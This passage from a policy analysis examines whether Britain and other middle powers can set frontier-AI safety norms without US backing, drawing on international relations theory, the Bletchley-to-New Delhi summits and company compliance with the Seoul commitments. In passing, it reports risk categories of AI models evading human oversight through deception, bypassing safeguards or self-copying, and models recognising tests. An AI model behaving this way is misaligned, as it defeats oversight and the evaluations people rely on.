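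The best reply is that private deals have proved unreliable. Winter-Levy notes that Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, less than two weeks after the company had opened Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. A government that had given up a safety rule in exchange for Mythos would, for a time, have had neither the rule nor the model. Waiting is also risky. Bremmer (2026) expects the US and China to lock developing countries into bilateral arrangements for digital systems if middle powers do nothing.

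Members could also insure one another. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* proposes economic pacts modelled on NATO's guarantee, with members responding jointly to tariff pressure on any of them. In the example of Britain's and Japan's test methods, an American tariff threat left Japan with a payoff of 0 for matching Britain and 1 for going its own way. If the other members covered 2 of Japan's loss, it would match Britain after all. Hague reported in April that some European politicians wanted a trade pact of this kind with Canada and other countries, but that is far short of a promise to share the cost of another member's tariffs. The Washington think tank Brookings recommends a modest collective effort that avoids confrontation with either superpower. That would give Washington less to punish, but a bloc that rules out confrontation could hardly threaten to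 exclude American models.

### Britain outside the EU

The EU would be the natural core of such a bloc, since it already has a large single market and an AI Act. Britain gave up its vote on EU rules when it left, so if the bloc adopted something like the EU's requirements, British ministers could not expect to write them. They could copy them or try to negotiate an equivalent.

Defence procurement shows that countries outside the EU can join its schemes, and that the EU decides whom to admit. Canada has joined SAFE, the EU's joint defence procurement programme, which RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* values at £150 billion. Britain remains outside, which Hague blames on "French intransigence", and is working on a separate procurement fund with the Netherlands and Finland. Britain could also form a separate group on AI, but that group would have a smaller market with which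 to influence developers than one that included the EU.

Britain is not the obvious leader either. It stayed out of the Norway–Finland call, which twenty countries and the EU supported. PYMNTS's summary of LaForge and Orr names other countries but not Britain. Even at the British High Commission in Ottawa, policy experts at a meeting talked of a middle-power coalition "potentially led by Canada", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

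Britain could offer the bloc a tester. A rule that admits only tested models needs someone competent to run the tests, and few members have anything like AISI. Chatham House also counts Britain's signing of Pax Silica, the Trump administration's supply-chain partnership with allies, among the country's advantages in rallying middle powers. But the signing could equally make other members wonder what Britain would do if Washington objected.

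Britain could also lose AISI's early access to American models. Ministers could limit this risk by giving the bloc AISI's methods and leaving other countries to impose the market condition. Britain would then benefit from safer models while those countries faced the retaliation, which is free-riding in Nordhaus's sense.

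## The case that norms without Washington fail or are the wrong aim

Britain's plans and those of the middle-power bloc assume that a norm made without the US government can be worth having. Some sceptics argue that such a norm would cover very little, because the developers, the chips and much of the relevant law are American. The US government thinks global AI rules would do harm even if they worked. Anton Leicht and others accept the aim of making AI safer but think middle powers should put their effort elsewhere.

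### American firms, chips and law

Britain's funding for AI safety is very small compared with American investment in AI. Citing Stanford's index, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded AISI in 2023. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), says that the major laboratories spend more than that in a week.

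The legal dependence is probably more serious, because American export law applies even to some chip-making equipment that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. This power can also affect more people than Washington targets. When Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models in June 2026, the company suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht had expected Washington to consider restricting who could use frontier models remotely, though he thought the administration was not yet inclined to do so.

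Countries that build their own AI still depend on the United States. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and factories, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export decisions.

Washington may also object to groups that other countries form. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the drafters wrote that countries in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain partnership, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, though the drafters did not name China. It is not publicly known whether officials sent the letter. If they did, the same wording could cover a British-led AI agreement, because Britain has signed Pax Silica.

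The usual reply is that the US also depends on its allies, because American AI companies cannot do without lithography machines, wafers and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings makes this point but advises against threatening to withhold those supplies, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Although mutual dependence gives Washington a reason for restraint, Britain cannot use it to make an American developer run a test.

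Sceptics would have to revise the dependence argument if a leading American developer continued a safety practice requested by foreign governments even after Washington told it to stop. Anthropic obeyed an order from Washington in June 2026.

### Whether cooperation needs a dominant state

Scholars of international relations have debated a general version of this question since the 1970s. Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and orderly world economy needs one dominant state, a hegemon, to maintain it. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave the classic example in *The World in Depression* (1973), arguing that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country kept markets open for surplus goods, lent steadily abroad or rescued banks in a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914 but could no longer afford to, while the United States had the money but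 would not. Frontier AI presents a similar problem, since Britain is willing to lead but lacks the power, and the United States has the power but is unwilling.

Kindleberger thought the leader supplied something everyone needed. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued instead that a dominant state writes the rules to suit itself and makes others follow them. That order weakens as the cost of running it rises and rivals catch up. Gilpin's view is worse for Britain because it implies that a rule the strongest state dislikes will not last.

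Invented numbers can illustrate the economic logic. Suppose a service to the world costs 10 a year to provide and is worth 30 in total. A country that receives half the benefit gets 15, so it will pay the whole cost even if nobody else contributes. If ten countries share the benefit equally, each gets 3, so none will pay alone.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985) pointed out in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* that a small group can take the hegemon's place. In the example, four of the ten countries could split the cost, pay 2.5 each and still come out 0.5 ahead. Each would rather be one of the six that pay nothing, which is the free-riding Nordhaus worried about. But if any of the four left, the other three would each pay more than the service was worth to them and it would stop, so each of the four has a reason to stay.

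Robert Keohane gave the best-known reply in *After Hegemony* (1984). He agreed that a hegemon makes cooperation easier to start, but argued that cooperation can continue after the hegemon declines. Governments keep international institutions going because these save them from negotiating each issue afresh and let them see who is keeping their promises. Institutions also bring the same governments together so often that cheating on one issue damages their reputation on others. Since an institution is harder to create than to maintain, members will keep one that they might never have managed to create from nothing.

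One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974. During the 1979 oil shock, its members scrambled for supplies and drove up the price. When war between Iran and Iraq cut supplies the next year, the agency's members urged companies to use their stocks instead of rushing to buy, and the price rose much less. Stocks were unusually high by then, so the agency was only partly responsible for the smaller rise.

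Keohane's reply is of limited help to Britain for two reasons. First, he studied institutions that the United States had helped to found and still belonged to, so he showed that cooperation can survive a weaker America, not an absent or hostile one. Second, Snidal's argument about small groups applies only to goods the group can produce itself. Middle powers can jointly produce test methods, incident report forms and trained evaluators, but however many of them contribute, they cannot make OpenAI delay a model.

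The international network of AI institutes, which the US government first convened in San Francisco in November 2024, is a small, ongoing test of Keohane's argument. The network would support Keohane if it kept producing joint tests that members used after American interest had faded, and Gilpin if its work shrank to whatever CAISI, the American institute, still wanted to do.

### The American government's objection

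President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. He said his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

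His officials had already explained the reasons in more detail. JD Vance, the vice president, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He added that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that September that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said so again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

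Vance's point about incumbents is the best part of the argument about innovation. A test that costs every developer the same amount is a much heavier burden for a small company than for Google. His point also weakens the reply that the industry itself wants oversight. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were heading to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected. They run two of the richest AI developers, so Vance could say he had predicted this.

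One argument against such rules is that they would bind Americans more tightly than their Chinese rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. An agreement without checks would hold back whichever side kept its word. China also has strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rule requiring tests before sale might delay an American product while customers downloaded a Chinese one that regulators could not easily stop.

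How much either argument matters depends on how long testing delays a release. The delay may be trivial if outside evaluators work while the developer is still preparing the release, but not if they add months. If the arguments are right, developers that accept outside testing should release new models noticeably less often than those that refuse, and the American lead over China should narrow where testing is strictest. If neither happened, the first two American arguments would be hard to defend. Changes in the lead would be difficult to attribute to testing, though, because chips and talent also affect it.

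Washington's third argument concerns who has the right to decide, so it does not depend on release schedules. *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (Qazinform, 2026) reports that Trump also rejected global government and global taxes in his UN speech. American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly, but not a UN official. Trump is less opposed to oversight when Americans do it, and he has said the Justice Department could monitor the technology if necessary.

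This argument has good answers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". If he is right, keeping international bodies out would not leave voters in charge. Sovereignty also supports letting Britain set conditions on models sold in Britain. Yet Vance said in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, so the administration's objection covers other countries' national laws as well as global bodies. The administration also weakens its case against outside control when it cuts off foreign users of American models by decree.

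The Trump administration was discussing an AI communication channel with China in the same week that Trump denounced global rules, so it was willing to deal directly with other governments, but it is hostile to supervision. British officials could share test methods with CAISI without provoking that hostility, but Burnham's "single set of global principles and standards" comes close to what Kratsios said the US would reject.

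### Spending the effort elsewhere

Leicht addresses campaigners and policy experts who worry about the same dangers as AISI's staff. He argues that trying to steer American and Chinese AI development from a middle power fails and does damage.

Leicht thinks rules that work through a consumer market do best the first time they are tried. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, succeeded because officials wrote it while few leaders were watching, and by the time opposition grew, companies had built their compliance systems around it. He argues that AI has lost this advantage, because heads of government now follow it closely and Washington watches for attempts to constrain American companies. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration for help. Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is effective for now, but doubts that it adds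 enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

The damage he describes is to advocates' reputations. American opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European-style regulation. In middle powers, advocates seem to be asking governments to use scarce influence over the US to secure a benefit for the whole world. He praises the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI for setting out honestly what it would take for middle powers to force the issue, including, on his reading, a threat to critical digital infrastructure. He thinks no government would accept such a plan, since each member of the coalition would gain so much by defecting.

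Leicht would put the same people to work on problems that middle-power governments can solve for themselves:

- Defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI. The US might respond to these threats by regulating models, but a government that cannot do so has to fund defences.
- Protection against economic collapse. If AI moves income from domestic workers to American laboratories, a middle power cannot easily tax the laboratories to pay for welfare.
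- Prevention of wars and desperate acts. A country that feels threatened by AI might attack a rival before its advantage disappears, or cut off chip supplies to stop AI development altogether.

He also wants them to help write national AI strategies, and he concedes that countries strengthened this way might one day influence frontier development.

Brookings proposes a way to gain that strength and keep enough capacity and choice that relying on American or Chinese AI does not mean obedience. Europe, Japan and South Korea would commit part of their public purchasing to one another's suppliers in hospitals, power grids and similar systems, where who controls the software matters more than its price. European public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU's current tender for AI computing centres has €10 billion or less in public money behind it. Brookings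 contrasts Airbus, which had customers with binding orders, with the European cloud project Gaia-X, which had little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for delivering. It names Britain among the countries that could join later.

Leicht's argument is strong against plans to limit what American laboratories build, but weaker against the norms Britain is best placed to spread. No American politician will lose an election because Japan adopts AISI's test methods. The trade-off he describes is also more severe for a small campaign group than for a government with a testing institute. A country needs to know what models can do before it can defend itself against them, so the same evaluators can work on both resilience and an international standard. Government buyers could require those tests in their contracts without regulating anyone.

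His alternative also has a gap, because better defences help against people who misuse a model but do much less if an American developer loses control of one. That danger depends mostly on what happens inside the laboratory, where he thinks middle powers should stop trying to have influence.

Leicht's writing suggests that "cannot" overstates his position. In *The Awareness Gap*, he accepts that middle powers could slow AI by restricting chip-making machines, which he calls a "desperation move", or by passing rules that cut developers' foreign revenue. His real claim is that middle powers would lose too much by trying, and evidence could settle that. If governments that pressed for safety rules got worse terms on chips and models than similar governments that kept quiet, he would be right. If their terms were about the same, the pressure would have done them little harm, and even a modest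 effect on developers would make it worthwhile.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the present. They think the US has no incentive to limit its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that better-designed summits will not change this. But they think a serious AI crisis might, because leaders would have to decide quickly and would find it harder to block action. They want governments to prepare now for that moment.

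Three earlier crises differed in how much international cooperation they produced. The financial crash of 2008 hit all the major economies at once, officials understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments agreed tougher rules on bank capital. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. Covid-19 was far worse than either but left few lasting international arrangements. Governments argued over its origin, experts became politically divisive, and the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate a response.

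Wilkinson and colleagues infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is plain and hurts all the major powers alike, and when trusted experts and a suitable institution are already in place. They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, agree what would trigger emergency powers, and open private channels to one another. They also recommend giving AI institutes a formal role in responding to emergencies and having the international network host teams of experts who could move quickly across borders. Most of this does not require US agreement. It also fits Keohane's point that keeping an institution is easier than creating one, since the harder work of creating institutions would be done before a crisis.

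The United States was at the centre of the 2008 response, their strongest case, so it shows that a crisis can lead Washington to cooperate but not that other countries can manage without it. An AI crisis also might not hurt everybody equally. If an American model shut down European hospitals, the aftermath might look more like Covid, with governments arguing over blame. Preparing to act afterwards also assumes that governments can recover from the first crisis, but the authors' scenarios include loss of control over an AI system, from which recovery might not be possible.

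One of their own examples suggests that governments do not always need a disaster before they act. In 2016, governments amended the treaty on the ozone layer to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Once their interests had aligned, they adopted a version of a US-led draft that had been ready for years. Britain could likewise keep a draft on incident reporting ready for a change of US president.

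The paper calls its approach "explicitly second-best" and says only that progress *may* depend on a crisis, which is hard to disprove. A binding US-China agreement on frontier models, reached in calm conditions, would count heavily against this claim, as would a serious AI disaster that met all the paper's conditions and still produced no new rules.

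## What governments agreed at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023 and issued joint texts at each. The United States signed at the first two under President Biden, refused at the third under President Trump, and endorsed the declaration at the fourth. Comparing the summits gives only a rough idea of how much American support matters, because the host and subject also changed each time.

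### Bletchley's two agreements

The Bletchley summit produced a broad declaration and a much narrower plan for testing models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, adopted the declaration alongside the EU on 1 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

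The Bletchley Declaration created no duties. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies, which they expected to differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

The next day a smaller group, which did not include China, went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The governments planned to develop common methods and, where it was safe, to share results with other countries where a company would deploy the model.

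The plan's wording leaves Britain in a weak position. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this means Washington should ensure that outsiders test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and London should do the same for the few models developed in Britain. The participants added that governments are still responsible for protecting their own citizens from critical risks when a company deploys a model in their country. That gives Britain a reason to test American models, but no right of access to them.

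Britain launched its AI safety institute at the summit, and by May 2024 the UK government reported that the United States, Japan and Singapore had launched their own. But none of these governments had promised to make testing compulsory, and the participants appointed nobody to check whether they carried out the plan.

### What Washington added

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would set up its own AI safety institute, less than a week after Sunak had announced the British one.

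American support mattered more to the testing plan than to the declaration. The other 27 countries could have agreed on a description of the danger without the United States. But the testing plan relied on each government to take responsibility for its own developers, and nine of the ten companies in the testing group were American or had an American parent (the exception was France's Mistral). Without the United States, no government would have been responsible for most of the models. The executive order also gave the American government a legal claim to test results, which Britain did not have.

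On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Much of what the US had added to Bletchley depended on that order, so a new president could undo it, but he could not undo the parts that Britain ran and paid for, which were its own institute and a scientific report on AI risks.

### Seoul's severe risks and missing thresholds

At the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-chaired six months after Bletchley, governments described the dangers of AI more precisely. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the texts. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of the ten countries in the Bletchley testing group signed a short declaration with the EU, and a statement of intent to link their safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement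 the next day. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

The ministers identified two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, which had worried the Bletchley signatories, although AISI's Mythos evaluation two years later tested a model's ability to carry them out.

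The governments also planned to work out thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe if its developer did nothing to reduce them. This definition leaves out safeguards to separate what a model can do from how well its developer guards it. Choosing the number is the hard part. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 in 100 untrained people can complete a difficult laboratory task using the internet, and 6 in 100 can do it with a model's help. Governments would have to decide whether four more successes per 100 people count as meaningful assistance, who should run the trial, and what a company must do if its model crosses the threshold.

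Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that Britain would keep playing "the leading role" in this work. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the ministers' statement as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers wrote only of an "ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in France. Neither the joint statement from that summit nor the New Delhi declaration a year later contained thresholds.

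Meanwhile, companies wrote their own thresholds into the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The closest thing to an official list of risks is in the EU's code of practice, which directs developers to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But the code is voluntary and applies only to models in the EU market.

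The thresholds did not appear. Governments went on to form a network of institutes that work on test methods, but they made no visible progress on pass marks. The game theory predicts that difference, but there are other possible explanations. The deadline fell three weeks after Trump took office, and the ministers had said they needed more data on some of the risks.

### Paris: the hosts change the subject

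France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, in collaboration with India, and called it the AI Action Summit. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, say the organisers chose the name to look beyond safety and the risks of frontier AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Leaders in Seoul were already using the name in May 2024, well before the American election, so the change of US president cannot explain why safety lost its place at the top of the agenda.

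People who had long thought the summits paid too much attention to hypothetical disasters welcomed the new agenda, which covered energy use, bias and models' poor performance outside the English-speaking world. Those who had hoped for decisions on advanced AI were disappointed, and regretted that the programme gave companies no clear opportunity to report on their Seoul promises.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of its signatories, covers access to AI, jobs, energy and open models. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risks they named were those to "information integrity", broadly whether people can trust what they read and see.

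That list had 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on it, and Bruun and colleagues later counted 62 states. The signatories included 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries, among them China and close US allies such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. The absence of the US evidently did not stop its allies from signing a mild text.

The signatories also kept one of their promises without American help. They had reaffirmed a plan for a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN dialogue on AI governance, and the General Assembly adopted the rules for both without a vote in August 2025. The next month, the United States rejected the dialogue at the Security Council and did not attend the dialogue's launch. Both bodies can exist without the United States, where most developers are based, because neither can tell developers what to do.

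### Why the United States and Britain refused

The US government declined to explain why it had not signed, the Law Gazette reported. Vance gave a strong hint when he told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). American officials had also reportedly questioned the phrase "sustainable and inclusive" in the draft (The Independent, 2025, *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’*).

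Britain gave nearly the opposite reason, that the text was too weak. A government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street insisted that the decision was not about the US. Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same explanation in a letter to a fellow peer and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross 2025).

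Few observers found this convincing at the time. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that refusing to sign could undercut Britain's credibility on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would keep open the chance to work closely with American partners.

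The British explanation has some support. The Paris statement contained almost nothing on national security, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged governments not to sign it. Within days of the summit, the British government renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute.

The strongest evidence against Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris declaration came a year later, when Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi text has no more on national security than the Paris one and even less on global governance, so Britain's objections should have applied to it at least as strongly. The obvious difference is that the United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

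That does not prove Britain was following Washington. Ministers might say the New Delhi text promised too little on governance to be unclear, and they may also have wanted to please India. But if Britain will sign a weak text only when the United States does, other middle powers have reason to doubt that it would sign a strong one alone.

### New Delhi: nearly everybody signs

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had the broadest support of the four. Its declaration came out a day later than expected, with 88 countries and organisations endorsing it (Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran and Israel.

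The signatories agreed about access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It also omits "sustainable" and "inclusive", which reportedly bothered American officials in Paris. In a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the value of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

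Nolan reports that some attendees thought the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Indian officials expected more than $200 billion in investment over two years. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, and Kratsios urged countries to build their own AI on top of American technology. Companies promised to publish data on how people use their AI systems and to test those systems in more languages.

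Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, thought it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped these would lead to binding agreements.

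The table compares the four texts' wording on severe risk and grades what governments promised. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which more countries signed than the leaders' declaration. The EU endorsed all four texts.

| Summit | Countries that signed | Wording on severe risk | Main promises, with their strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28, including the US, UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Government-backed testing: followed by some. Scientific report: followed |
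| Seoul, 2024 | 27, including the US and UK but not China | "Severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons, or from evading human oversight | Cooperation between institutes: followed. Thresholds: stated |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 at first, including China but not the US or UK | None | UN panel and dialogue: followed. Work on information integrity: stated |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90, including the US, UK and China | None | Voluntary platforms and principles: stated |

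Governments made promises at all four summits without asking anyone to check whether they had kept them or agreeing on a penalty for breaking them. AISI evaluates what companies have built, but not whether governments have kept these promises.

More countries signed as the texts included less about danger, partly because Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, while France and India invited most of the world. The 90 countries that signed in New Delhi are nearly half the UN's membership, far above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. But passing that threshold did little for AI safety, because the countries had agreed to almost nothing that would require frontier developers to change what they do.

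Bletchley is the only summit of the four where both the United States and China signed a statement about severe risk. The United States later signed a specific text in Seoul without China, and both countries signed a vague one in New Delhi. For British officials planning the G20, the American endorsement in New Delhi shows that the Trump administration will join a multilateral AI text if it is voluntary and leaves safety measures to industry. It is much less certain that the administration would accept even the wording agreed at Bletchley in 2023.

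### The International AI Safety Report

Britain's most lasting achievement at Bletchley may be the scientific report it commissioned there. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament described it as a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI. He and the other experts were to bring together research from around the world on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

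An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support later editions. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Bruun and colleagues report that the Paris organisers did not invite Bengio to present its conclusions on the official programme, so he discussed them at side events. The texts signed in Paris and New Delhi do not mention the report.

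The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. About thirty countries and organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had supported the first edition, commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version.

The report survived partly because the experts who write it decide what to publish, while the panel that governments nominate can only advise. The IPCC, which Sunak took as his model, requires governments to approve the summary of each climate report line by line. Under such a rule, American officials could have delayed the 2026 edition or weakened its conclusions. However, governments can more easily ignore a text they have not approved.

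The 2026 edition is also relevant to the work that governments left unfinished after Seoul. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is very close to what the ministers had called a severe risk, but the companies had to decide for themselves when their models had reached it. The edition also finds that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes the results of pre-release testing harder to trust.

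The UN's new panel will study some of the same questions. It has 40 members from all regions, whom the General Assembly appointed early in 2026, and its remit includes the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. Governments that signed nothing at Bletchley may trust it more than a report that Britain started. But the General Assembly also set the members' terms, so Britain has much less influence over what the panel studies. If governments come to rely on the UN panel instead, Britain will have helped to establish the practice of consulting scientists about AI but lost its role as host.

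## Whether companies kept the safety promises made in Seoul

At the 2024 Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea obtained safety promises directly from AI developers. These Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test so far of whether middle powers can launch a norm that American companies will follow. The test is imperfect because the Biden administration took part in the summit and supported its aims. But the companies' main deadline came after the change of president, so most of them had to decide whether to keep their promises under a government with little interest in AI safety.

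### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit in February 2025. It also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. In extreme cases, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

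Two less prominent provisions turned out to be important. First, companies would set their own thresholds, taking advice "as appropriate" from the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. For most signatories that meant the US government, not the British or South Korean government. Second, the companies said their approach to all eight parts might change as the science developed, and that they would publicly explain their reasons if it did.

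### Who signed and who published

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. Chinese companies thus made a promise about severe risks even though their government signed nothing at the summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never joined.

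METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. The table sorts the twenty signatories by home country, using the December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Home country | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai |
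| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as having failed to keep their promises, which brings its total to eight of the twenty companies.

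The number of published safety frameworks then stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March 2025 and twelve again in December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework.

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine others, although Britain and South Korea had no more influence over the American companies than over the rest. Being close to a summit host also made little difference to compliance. France hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due, but its leading developer did not produce one.

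A more likely explanation is that the big American laboratories faced the most scrutiny and already had staff working on the subject. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar split in the voluntary pledges that sixteen companies made to President Biden's White House from July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such pledges, all scored at least 66%. The other ten averaged about 41%. Companies were also uneven in keeping promises made directly to the American government, so a lack of American sponsorship is not enough to explain the gaps after Seoul.

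### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a very weak document. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the Paris summit and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, though both had published something. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

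*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment. It scores all twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing them (21%), reducing them (41%) and governance (49%). OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

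These numbers look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately measured a young industry against practices that other industries had developed over decades. A company would score 54% if it copied the strongest provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, which is a better guide to what is feasible.

The results on thresholds are more damaging, because thresholds were central to the Seoul promise. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed one, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider", which left them free to decide whether to pause development.

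SaferAI scored whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold it had set far too high. It also looked only at the frameworks, so a company with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

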